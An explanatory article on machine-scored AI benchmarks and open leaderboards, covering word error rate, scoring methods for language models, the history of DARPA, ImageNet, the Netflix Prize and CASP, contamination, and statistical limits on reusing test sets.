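# Machine-scored tasks and open leaderboards in AI: why they produce measurable progress and where they fail

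## What a machine-scored task and an open leaderboard are

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a shared test that researchers use to compare systems built by different people. It consists of a task definition, a set of test items and a scoring rule. A task is machine-scored if it is defined exactly enough for a program to score any submitted output. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores. Researchers have long used benchmarks to guide work on speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. They now also use them for large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage and can therefore answer questions or write code.

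Researchers call the wider practice the common task method, or common task framework. Everyone works on the same data and is scored automatically, using a published metric, on withheld test items. The method took hold in American government-funded speech and language research in the late 1980s. The statistician David Donoho wrote in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially the ones that applied it systematically. Critics object that benchmarks measure the wrong things and that scores lose their meaning once people compete on them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts these objections and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", but still credits them with driving the field.

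### The parts of a benchmark

In speech recognition, the task definition can be a single sentence: given a recording, write down the words the speaker said. Entrants build their systems from the training data, which are recordings with correct transcripts. The test set contains other recordings, whose correct transcripts serve as the reference. The metric is a formula for calculating how much a system's transcript differs from the reference. The scoring program applies the formula, and the leaderboard publishes the results.

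*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical account of what conclusions benchmark scores can support, lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric and a leaderboard. The scoring program should count as a separate component, because two programs can apply the same formula to the same transcript and return different numbers.

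Machine-scored tasks differ in who holds the test set. In Donoho's description, a referee keeps it locked away, runs each submitted system on it and reports the score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) is setting up a programme of this type, offering to test volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public table for automatic speech recognition, is less strict. According to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a team entering a system submits its evaluation scripts and its own results, and the organisers rerun the scripts before updating the table. In March 2026 the leaderboard covered 86 systems from 26 organisations. Anyone can download its test recordings, so keeping them out of training data depends mostly on licence terms and the entrants' own restraint.

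### A worked example: word error rate

Suppose a doctor dictates a sentence of ten words: "The patient should not take the tablets before the operation." A system writes: "The patient should take the tablets before an operation." It has dropped "not" and replaced one "the" with "an". The standard metric, which NIST's *ASR Metrics* sets out, is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

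This example has one substitution, one deletion and no insertions, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 20%. A lower rate is better, but zero is not always the natural standard for comparison, since the human-written closed captions in one collection NIST used had a word error rate of 10.3%.

The program must first align the words of the output with those of the reference. NIST's scoring program, sclite, searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty, where a match adds 0, an insertion or deletion adds 3 and a substitution adds 4. It then counts each error once, whatever its penalty. Comparing the words by position would give seven errors, because every word after the missing "not" sits one place too early.

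Nobody has to read the output to score it, and anyone with the two texts can repeat the computation. People decide beforehand what counts as an error. Speech researchers agreed, for example, that where a speaker slurs "what are", a system may write either "what are" or "what're", and that it should lose nothing for leaving out a word too mumbled to hear. Other decisions are built into the code that standardises both texts before comparing them. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) describes a speaker who says "One hundred, two, one, one" and a system that writes "100, 2, 1, 1". Many evaluations borrow their standardising rules from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and these rules merge the reference into the single word "10211" but turn the output into "100 2 one one". The output then has one substitution and three insertions against a one-word reference, which is a word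 error rate of 400%, although most readers would call the transcript perfect.

The formula for word error rate also reflects a choice to give every word the same weight, including "not" and "the". A second system that writes "The patient should not take a tablet before the operation" also makes two errors and scores 20%. Its transcript is harmless, while the first system's reverses the doctor's instruction.

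### Four ways to score a language model

Evaluators compare a speech recognition system's output with one reference transcript, but a language model may answer a question in many acceptable ways. Evaluators have four main methods of scoring such answers.

| Method | Can a program compute the score? | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Match the output with a known answer | Yes | The questions, the answer key and what counts as a match |
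| Run unit tests on code | Yes | The specification and the cases to test |
| Ask people to choose between two answers | No, a program only tallies the votes | Who votes, on which prompts, and every verdict |
| Ask another model to judge | Yes, but no exact rule defines the right verdict | The judging model, its instructions and the criteria |

Matching an answer to the key is simplest with multiple-choice questions, where the program compares one letter with another. If the question is open-ended and the answer key lists "100", someone has to decide whether "100 °C" and "one hundred degrees" also count as correct.

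Unit tests are small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the output. For a function that finds the median of a list, a test might supply 3, 1 and 2 and check that the function returns 2. Code that sorts the list and returns the middle item will pass. It may still fail on a list of four numbers, which has no middle item, but the score will reflect that only if the test writer included such a list.

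In a paired comparison, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A program then converts many such votes into ratings. On one common scale, system A beats system B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their ratings, so a lead of 100 points means A wins about 64% of the time. No program can compute the votes themselves, and two voters may disagree about the same pair. Paired comparisons can therefore supply the rankings for a leaderboard, but they are not machine-scored tasks in the strict sense.

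A judging model replaces the voter, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). This is cheap and fast, but the score is one model's assessment of another's output, and a different judge or a reworded rubric may change it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member intergovernmental body, therefore asks evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to validate automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can itself push evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can easily score.

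### The argument for the method

The case for machine-scored tasks with open leaderboards rests on a chain of conditions:

1. Everyone faces the same test.
2. Anyone can compute the score.
3. The test items are unseen.
4. The score tracks something that people want.
5. Entrants cannot influence the scoring.

If all of these conditions hold, a better score is public evidence of a better system, and a sceptic can accept it without trusting the team that built the system.

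The shared test makes scores comparable. When one team reports 5% word errors on audiobooks and another reports 9% on recorded meetings, nobody can tell from those figures which system is better. The scoring program has to be shared too, because a change in how it treats numerals can change the score of an identical system.

A computed score is more credible because a rival who doubts it can run the code and check whether the number matches. Scoring is also fast, so a researcher can try a change and learn within minutes or hours whether it helped. The thousandth entry takes about as little work to score as the first.

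The items must be unseen because a system that has stored the answers can repeat them without being able to work them out. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A team can also learn about hidden items indirectly, by adjusting its system after every score it receives. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes how the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, guarded against this. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret. It used half to score the running leaderboard and the other half to determine who won the million dollars. The 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions, so they had a great deal of feedback from the leaderboard to adjust to.

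A team can influence its own score in ways that look innocent. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a neural network learns a curve and must then extend it beyond the range of its training data. They trained the network 1,000 times, changing only the random starting values, and the error ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. A team that scores its own work can retrain until it gets an error near 29 and publish that. A referee can prevent this by withholding the test set and limiting the number of attempts. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends leaving both the dataset and the evaluation to impartial third parties. More crudely, submitted code that runs in the same environment as its unit tests might overwrite them.

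The remaining requirement is that the score track something people want. A contest can meet the other conditions by being fair, repeatable and secure, and still reward an ability that nobody needs. Researchers call the underlying issue construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability its users think it measures. Even a sound metric may cover only part of what a user cares about. In the March 2026 results of the Open ASR Leaderboard, the most accurate system for short English recordings had an average word error rate of 5.42% and transcribed audio at 525 times real-time speed. The tenth-place system had an error rate of 6.05% but ran at 3,390 times real-time speed, so it may well be the better choice for someone with a vast archive to transcribe.

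### Training on a supplied dataset and training on the web

Older benchmarks came with their own training data. The most common version of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Anyone can check whether the two sets overlap. When all teams train on the same 60,000 images, a better score is also evidence of a better learning method.

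Benchmarks for language models often supply only test items and a scoring program. Developers gather their own training text, much of it by copying large parts of the web, and outsiders seldom know exactly what it contains. Test questions posted online can end up in that text. Even if none do, one model may have been trained on far more questions of the same type than another. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) distinguishes this kind of preparation from contamination, in which the test items themselves are in the training text. Hardt's essay compares it to an exam in which a weaker student who crammed outscores a stronger one who did not. A gap on the leaderboard may therefore come from differences in method, data, computing power or this kind of preparation, and readers cannot tell which from the leaderboard alone.

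### Level, ranking and ability

People who report progress on a benchmark may mean that a system's absolute score has risen, that it has moved up the ranking, or that it has more of the underlying ability, which is usually what the reader wants to know.

The size of a system's improvement doesn't determine where it ranks. In the March 2026 speech table, the top three systems for short English recordings had word error rates of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%. The second could have taken first place by lowering its error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A system that went from 9% to 7.5% would have improved much more and still ranked outside the top thirty.

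The relation between level and ability needs a little notation. Let f be a system, let x be a test item with correct answer y, and let ℓ measure the error of the system's answer. The level on a test of n items is the average error on those items:

measured error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

In the narrowest sense, a system's ability is its expected error, meaning its average error over all the items that the same source could have produced. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the measured error can be treated as an estimate of the expected error if the items are independent of the systems, are drawn at random from one source, and are numerous enough. With 1,000 such questions, a model that answers 80% correctly has a score with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from random sampling alone, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence that one model is better than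 another. Even a good estimate from audiobooks applies only to audiobooks, and concluding that the system will cope in a noisy hospital ward takes a further argument.

Contamination can distort the scores, the ranking or both. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked. Model A would answer 70% of new questions correctly, and Model B would answer 72%. If only A has memorised the leaked questions, it scores 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73% and overtakes B. If both have memorised them, B scores 74.8% and still leads, so the ranking is right but both scores are too high.

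A benchmark can also stop working without a leak if it saturates, meaning that the best systems score so high, or so close together, that the benchmark no longer separates them. On the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, error rates ran from 12% for a simple linear method down to 0.7%, a spread of more than a thousand test images. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, so even a real advance could improve the result on only a handful of images. Saturation can also set in well below a perfect score if the remaining unsolved items have wrong reference answers or no clear answer.

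## The historical record: speech recognition, ImageNet and protein structure

In the 1960s American funders lost trust in machine translation and speech recognition research and largely stopped paying for it. In the 1980s a programme manager adopted the common task method, which uses shared tests, to persuade them to start again. The method's best-known successes came later, in image recognition, film recommendation and protein biology. These cases are the main evidence that it speeds up research, but they are weaker evidence than they look because computing power, datasets and budgets were also growing.

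### Pierce and the funding gap

In April 1964 three US government agencies jointly set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to review machine translation. According to *ALPAC* (1996), a history of the committee, two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress. The committee reported in 1966, and the government stopped funding the field. Mark Liberman notes in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, that the committee also proposed basic research in computational linguistics, which it compared to particle physics and described as considerably cheaper.

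Pierce turned to speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He accused the field of living on glamour and deceit. His more useful complaint was that a typical researcher built an elaborate system on a hunch, and the system then did very little or failed for obscure reasons. Nobody could build on the result, and Pierce called such work "an experience, not an experiment". He also thought that a machine able to take dictation from anyone would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, which implied that engineers should wait for the science.

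Liberman judged that the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. Most American companies and universities left speech recognition or retreated to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from a short list spoken by a known voice. IBM was an exception. Fred Jelinek, who joined in 1972, led a group there that worked on general dictation and compared algorithms on fixed training and test recordings, using a metric that a program could calculate. This met Pierce's complaint about method but did not settle the argument about intelligence, since engineers could measure whether a change to the system reduced the number of wrong words without having a theory of language.

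Elsewhere in artificial intelligence, money was easier to find until the boom ended in a bust. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a "pyramid system" in which researchers declared the problems in their last grant proposal solved and promised something more ambitious in the next. In the late 1980s, people told Church not to bother with labelling words as nouns or verbs, wrongly claiming that the field had already solved that and all the rest of syntax.

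### Wayne's programme

Charles Wayne started a speech recognition programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, in 1985 or 1986; Liberman's accounts give both dates. Every group in the programme received the same training and test material and knew in advance which automatic metric would apply. David Pallett, at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), ran the scoring, so neither the competing groups nor DARPA scored the results. Pallett had argued in 1985 that no test could fully characterise a speech recogniser, but that laboratories could usefully compare results if they shared recordings and documented their procedures.

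DARPA's main motive at first was to convince sceptics that the new programme would not repeat what Pierce had attacked. Church and Hestness believe that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Many of the researchers disliked the programme. According to Liberman, they complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. DARPA nevertheless extended the approach to text retrieval, information extraction, summarisation, machine translation and other problems.

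In a later lecture on the common task method, Liberman measured the method's spread by comparing two conferences. None of the 34 talks at the 1983 conference used a published dataset or a formal metric, while nearly all of the 274 talks at the 2010 conference used both. Church and Hestness similarly recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

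Those counts are evidence that researchers adopted the method, but error rates are needed to tell whether their systems got better. Liberman's example is a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs, on which the error rate fell from 36.7% in 2011 to 1.92% in 2015. That drop overstates the improvement, because the 36.7% comes from the weakest of several methods that the dataset's creators tried in 2011. Their best method had an error rate of 9.4%, so the error rate still fell roughly fivefold in four years.

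### Why Liberman thinks it worked

Liberman's simplest explanation is that error rates falling from year to year justified steady funding for decades, even when no commercially important product had appeared, because sponsors who could not follow the technical arguments could still see the improvement.

Once researchers had the scoring program on their own machines, people who had objected to official tests a few times a year began testing themselves every hour. Groups that used the same data and metric could understand each other's results and borrow each other's methods, so a common culture formed. Membership became valuable enough that groups without DARPA funding joined.

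These explanations depend on different parts of the method. Hourly testing needs only data and a scoring program, and Jelinek's group at IBM had both more than a decade before Wayne's programme began. A sponsor's confidence depends on the neutral referee, and the common culture depends on public data and published methods. A company that privately tests its own language model every hour therefore gets the benefit of frequent testing, but outsiders get neither independently checked results nor shared data and methods.

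According to Liberman, speech recognition and machine translation had become workable in many applications by 2010 "without any major breakthroughs", because a very large number of small improvements had accumulated. He thinks engineering may have come before science, the reverse of the order Pierce had assumed was necessary. Linguists can now use the tools engineers produced to study speech and text on a scale that was impossible before.

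### Donoho's three conditions

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, generalizes from this history to explain why some research moves fast. He attributes the speed of machine learning to three practices: researchers share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on challenges with a public leaderboard. Where all three are standard, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, and then modify it. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility. Ordinary open-source software is not enough, because repeating an experiment means rebuilding the whole computing environment in which it ran.

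Donoho supports the theory with cases in which one practice is absent.

| Missing practice | Example | What holds researchers back |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive challenge | Exploratory data analysis with shared data and code | Nobody has defined a task to improve on |
| Shared code | The Netflix Prize; DARPA's biometric contests | Entrants cannot build on each other's methods |
| Shared data | Clinical research on private patient records | Teams do not work on a common dataset |

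Donoho supports his claim that progress "seems notably slower" in such fields with examples rather than measured rates of progress, and some of the examples don't fit well. He credits challenges with bringing face, fingerprint and iris recognition from poor performance to human level, yet he also lists DARPA's biometric contests as a case where missing code blocked frictionless reproducibility. He also describes how Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, took over its field within a few months, mostly because it was easy to use and made attractive plots. Competing tools were available, and no leaderboard had ranked Seurat above them. Shared code alone can therefore spread a method quickly, whether or not it is the best one.

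The row about missing code matters most for language models. Several leading developers publish their models' scores but keep the code, training data and models private. By Donoho's standard, the contest shows who won, but few people can learn how they did it. He had already written in 2023 that some of the large internet companies were taking "a proprietary line".

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist who broadly agrees with Donoho, compares the process to distributed optimisation, in which many processors search for the best solution to one problem and share what they find. The dataset and the metric define the problem. Each research group acts as a processor, altering the best system it knows of and measuring the result, and shared code spreads the improvements between groups. This would explain how a field can advance without a theory of why its methods work. The comparison also suggests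 that research may share a familiar weakness of such searches. If every processor starts from the current best solution, all of them may converge on a good solution and miss a better one further away.

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Donoho's article with 16 replies, including Recht's. Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, shares Donoho's enthusiasm but objects that completely open, reproducible research can still be bad science. He had also heard computer scientists complain that much of the prominent work at their own conferences could not be reproduced. He attributes this to the pressure on laboratories to announce several breakthroughs a year, which encourages them to tune their methods to the problem at hand and leave the tuning out of the paper. He also objects to the idea, which Donoho endorses, that only research with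 all three practices is "truly empirical science". Because the practices are new, almost no earlier science would qualify.

Other replies, listed by title in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, a post on Gelman's blog, ask how far the model extends. Juliana Freire asks whether it can scale beyond machine learning, and Keyon Vafa asks whether causal inference is compatible with it. Vafa's question is hard because a patient either takes a drug or does not, so no test set can contain both outcomes for the same person. In the same post, Jessica Hullman agrees that withheld test data and common tasks have worked, but finds it hard to tell how much of the apparent success is overfitting to standard benchmarks. She suggests that progress is also fast because engineers can often build the evaluation metric into the quantity that a model is trained to optimise.

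### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest, the most often cited case, ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained systems on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and then used them to label photographs whose correct labels the organisers withheld. Because a photograph may contain several objects, a system could give five labels for each one, and it made an error only if the correct label was not among them.

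| Year | Winning error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a neural network with many layers. Its error rate was 15.3% with extra training images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Similar neural networks had existed since the 1980s, but most computer vision specialists preferred other methods. A lead of more than ten percentage points was hard to dismiss, because the winners had not designed the test and could not score it themselves. Within a few years, almost everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

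The ImageNet contest made one large gain credible to people who had been inclined to doubt it, whereas the speech contests that Liberman describes helped researchers collect many small gains. By 2017 the best systems made fewer errors than a trained human volunteer, whose error rate was about 5%, and there was little left for the contest to measure. Later experiments collected new photographs to test whether the improvement carried over to them.

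In the slides *Reproducibility and frugality in AI benchmarking*, Moreau (2025), a researcher at the French institute Inria, concludes from the 2012 result that benchmarks are important for driving AI research. Donoho goes further and argues that deep learning was replaceable. He thinks other designs that needed less computing power and were easier to explain could have produced the same jump in 2012, and that if someone had entered one of them, it might have attracted the investment and the thousands of researchers instead. His claim can't be tested, but if it is right, the contest sped up the search while also sending almost everyone toward whichever design happened to be entered first, a weakness that Recht's comparison would lead one to expect.

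### The Netflix Prize

To win the Netflix Prize, a team had to beat the accuracy of the company's own predictions by 10%. The metric was the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Ratings ran from one to five stars, and Netflix's system had an error of 0.9525 on the deciding test set. The winners reached 0.8567 in 2009, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival team had the same score to four decimal places but lost because it submitted its entry about 20 minutes later.

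Donoho warns that a collection of arbitrary adjustments can win a close contest by chance, and that only a community that can inspect and review the methods will show which ideas deserve to last. The Netflix teams described their main ideas in papers but did not generally share code. Both leading entries blended the predictions of hundreds of models. Netflix put two algorithms from an early stage of the competition into service but never adopted the final blend, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. The contest reduced the error by the amount Netflix had asked for, but most of the practical value came well before the end.

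### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well scientists can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The organisers use proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out, or are about to, and have not yet published. This is an unusually strong safeguard because every round has new test items and no entrant can have seen the answers.

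The main score runs from 0 to 100. The scoring program lays the predicted shape over the real one, calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and averages the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. A prediction that places 60%, 75%, 90% and 99% of the amino acids within those distances scores 81. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with an experimental result.

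The best team's typical score on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, stayed at around 40 or below for the decade up to 2016. In 2018 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to just under 60. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all proteins tested. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

CASP defined the problem so exactly that a company with little history in the field could enter, and when the company succeeded, structural biologists accepted the result almost at once. Believers in the method can cite both facts, but CASP fits poorly with the theory that shared data, shared code and challenges produce rapid progress. Donoho says that the contest followed all three principles rigorously for three decades and improved predictions gradually. It had been running for over twenty years when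 the rapid progress began, so it can't by itself explain why the jump came in 2018 and not in 2008. By 2018, deep learning had arrived, and so had a team with, in Donoho's words, "overwhelming computational resources". AlphaFold also learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had spent half a century determining.

### Other explanations for the progress

ImageNet and AlphaFold are famous because they succeeded, which makes it harder to infer from these histories that the method causes progress. *Human brain mapping at the singularity*, an article on what Donoho's ideas could mean for neuroscience, moves from the Nobel Prize for protein structure to the hope that similar approaches will advance brain mapping. That hope is reasonable, but one success is little evidence that the method will work in another field.

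DARPA's own programmes make a better sample, because the agency applied much the same method to several problems, with mixed results. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, reviewed six of them. Speech recognition had improved significantly. Text retrieval had levelled off, with 30 to 40% of returned documents relevant, and even heavy manual work on the queries could raise that only to about 50%. Information extraction, where a system fills in a form with facts from a news story, was at around 50% after a long series of contests. Sparck Jones attributes part of the difference to the tasks. People agree on which words a speaker said but much less on which facts in a story about a kidnapping count as the reason for it, and running a contest does not resolve that disagreement.

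According to Church and Hestness, information retrieval researchers had promoted shared tasks since the 1960s, long before speech researchers did. If shared tasks were enough to produce rapid progress, retrieval should have been far ahead by 2001.

Computing power is the most obvious rival explanation for this progress. Donoho himself estimated that the world's computing capacity had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the start of the smartphone era, and that better ways of organising computation had added another 1,000-fold gain. Krizhevsky's team needed graphics processors to train AlexNet in under a week. Sparck Jones remarks that people who credited the older speech contests with raising performance also credited more powerful machines.

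Donoho answers that challenges had already produced the same kind of improvement in earlier decades, with other techniques and far smaller computers. This counts against the idea that deep learning explains everything. It is weaker evidence that contests mattered separately from computing power, since computers were also improving quickly in the 1980s and 1990s. The effect of money is even harder to separate. After 2012 companies spent billions of dollars on deep learning, partly because of the ImageNet result. That spending would have improved the systems with or without a leaderboard, so how much credit the contest deserves depends on whether the investment counts as a separate cause or as one of the contest's effects.

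A controlled comparison would settle more of this, but nobody assigned some fields to hold contests and others to go without. Some fields do lack the three practices. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large check of published analyses in which only 31% of the workflows could be reproduced, and recommends that psychologists adopt the habits of machine learning. But psychologists also have smaller datasets, noisier measurements and human subjects, any of which could slow their progress. The figure is therefore good evidence that analyses are hard to reproduce, but poor evidence of how much fixing that would help.

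The common task framework that Kutz and colleagues proposed in 2025 for scientific machine learning may eventually be more informative than earlier attempts. In this field, models learn the behaviour of physical systems such as fluids from data, and researchers have usually chosen their own test problems and scored their own results. The framework scores every method on the same tasks, including forecasting, reconstructing a system's state from noisy measurements, and working with very little data. Powerful computers and deep learning reached the field before the contests did, so if progress now speeds up, the growth of computing will be a less convincing explanation than it is for ImageNet. New funding or better models from other fields could still explain the change.

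### Sparck Jones and the user's task

Sparck Jones, who had spent decades evaluating retrieval systems at Cambridge, doubted that the scores on DARPA's tests measured what mattered. The tests isolated a core ability, such as transcribing speech, on the assumption that a system with more of it would be more useful. She thought nobody had checked this assumption, and that whether it held depended on what the user was trying to do.

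Suppose a search for documents on modern laser printing returns two relevant ones with nearly the same information, in fifth and tenth place. The metric gives credit for both, although a user who has read the first learns almost nothing from the second. Refining the ranking formula won't fix this as long as the assessors judge each document separately, away from any real search.

Word error rate is a natural measure of speech transcription, but Sparck Jones points out that people seldom want a transcript for its own sake. Someone searching an archive of recordings needs the system to recognise the important terms, and the search engine will usually discard words like "the" and "of" anyway. In a spoken enquiry about flights, a system that mishears part of a request can ask a follow-up question. In her example, the conversation with the error takes no more turns than the one without it, and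 the traveller gets the same information. Reducing the error rate further may therefore not help either user.

The same output can also be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. A rough translation will do for someone skimming the titles of Japanese scientific papers, but would be dangerous in a commercial contract. Sparck Jones complained that the information extraction contests did not specify any purpose, so there was no way to say why one answer was right and another wrong.

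She wanted to keep the tests, which had produced solid technology in speech and retrieval. She thought they were still useful for components that users never see, such as a sentence parser. She proposed bringing in real users once the basic technology worked, which she admitted would be much harder and more expensive. It would also give up part of what made Wayne's programme succeed. Users differ, learn as they go and cannot repeat a search a thousand times overnight, so tests with users are slower and harder for a rival to reproduce. Machine translation researchers soon moved further towards automatic scoring by adopting BLEU, a metric published in 2002 whose agreement with human judges is still disputed.

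Sponsors noticed the problem too. Church and Hestness use the term "Godfrey's gap" for their colleague Jack Godfrey's observation that systems performed very differently in the standard academic contests and on the real tasks of the government agencies and companies paying for the research. Sponsors responded by adding contests on unfamiliar subject matter, on languages announced at short notice, and on languages with hardly any training data.

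## What theory says about reusing a test and combining many tests

Speech researchers at first resented a few official tests a year but ended up scoring their own systems every hour. Every score is another chance to mistake luck for improvement, so a test set may become unreliable after thousands of uses. Statisticians have worked out how fast that can happen. It depends much less on the number of systems tested than on whether people design new systems in response to earlier scores. A separate theory, from the study of elections, covers leaderboards that combine many tests into one ranking.

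### Models fixed in advance

Suppose researchers fix k models first, and only then draw n test items at random and score every model on them. A model's true accuracy is the share it would get right of all the items the same source could produce. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one model's score misses its true accuracy by more than ε:

P(miss by more than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

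The chance that at least one of the k models misses by that much is no greater than the sum of the k separate chances, which is 2k exp(−2ε²n). Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small failure probability d and solving for ε gives:

ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − d, all k scores are within ε of their true values. For 10,000 items, k = 1,000 models and d = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 2k/d is about 10.6, and ε is √(10.6/20,000), or about 2.3 percentage points.

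Because k appears only inside a logarithm, the margin grows slowly as models are added. It would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proved that no method of estimating the best score can avoid an error of order √(ln k / n), even when nobody adapts to the results.

Hoeffding's inequality holds at any level of accuracy, so it is conservative. For ImageNet's 50,000 public test images, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the scores of about 550 models are all within one percentage point of their true accuracy. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated the probabilities exactly for models that are 75.6% accurate and found that the same guarantee covers 257,397 models.

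### What changes when people respond to scores

The union bound adds up the chances of error over a list of models that could be written down before anyone sees the test. Adaptive reuse has no such list, because the second model depends on the first model's score. A test of n items has n + 1 possible scores, so a researcher who follows a fixed rule for reacting to scores might submit any of n + 1 second models, any of (n + 1)² third models, and up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible kth models. The union bound has to cover all of them. The logarithm of their number grows in proportion to k instead of ln k, so the error bound grows to order √(k/n), ignoring a further logarithmic factor. For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.32, which would allow a score to be wrong by tens of points.

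A well-known attack on leaderboards comes close to doing this much damage. A contest asks for yes/no labels on 10,000 items and publishes the accuracy of each entry. An entrant who has not looked at a single item proceeds as follows:

1. The entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each scores about 50%, typically half a point above or below.
2. The entrant reverses every answer in the lists that scored below half. A list that scored 49.6% becomes one that would score 50.4%, and 50.4% is now about the average for all 1,000.
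3. For each item, the entrant submits whichever answer most of the lists give.

On any one item, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are now right on average, typically varying by 16 either way, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. On new items, the lists are still random guesses and their majority is right 50% of the time, so the leaderboard score overstates the entrant's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

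Random guesses on 10,000 items rarely score more than two points away from 50%, so none of the 1,000 lists needed to break the guarantee for fixed models. The final entry broke it because the entrant built that entry from the lists' scores. Its excess is about a third of √(k/n), so four times as many lists would roughly double it.

Blum and Hardt analysed a version that discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, and proved that it also gains an amount of order √(k/n). They simulated it with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. Under the reporting rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, the public score improved quickly while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent this, because the proof allows rounding errors up to 1/√n, which is 1.6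 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

Honest researchers do not submit random guesses, but they use the scores in much the same way when they keep the changes that raised the score and blend their best models, as the leading Netflix Prize teams did with hundreds of models at a time. A company that tunes a product on one internal test set runs the same risk, even without a contest.

### Two ways of releasing less information

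Fresh test items are the simplest remedy. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends that organisers keep several test sets and turn the used one into a tuning set after each round of a contest. But new items cost money, and theorists have looked for ways to reuse old ones more.

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a rule for what a leaderboard reports. The organisers choose a margin, such as one point. If an entry beats the entrant's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the entrant learns only that the new entry was not clearly better.

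With a margin of one point, an entrant's displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many entries they make. The union bound then has far fewer possible histories to cover. With a suitable margin, the error in the displayed best score is of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a test of 10,000 items, going from 1,000 entries to a million raises this quantity by about 13%, while √(k/n) grows 32-fold. Other researchers had shown, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient procedure can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The Ladder avoids this limit because it does not give every entry an accurate score.

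Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a statistical test. Only a few of the top ten places changed. Because the contest had little overfitting, the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm to an honest ranking. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulated attack. The contest's own ranking was also less certain than it looked, since only two of the nine entries just behind the public leader differed from the leader by a statistically significant amount.

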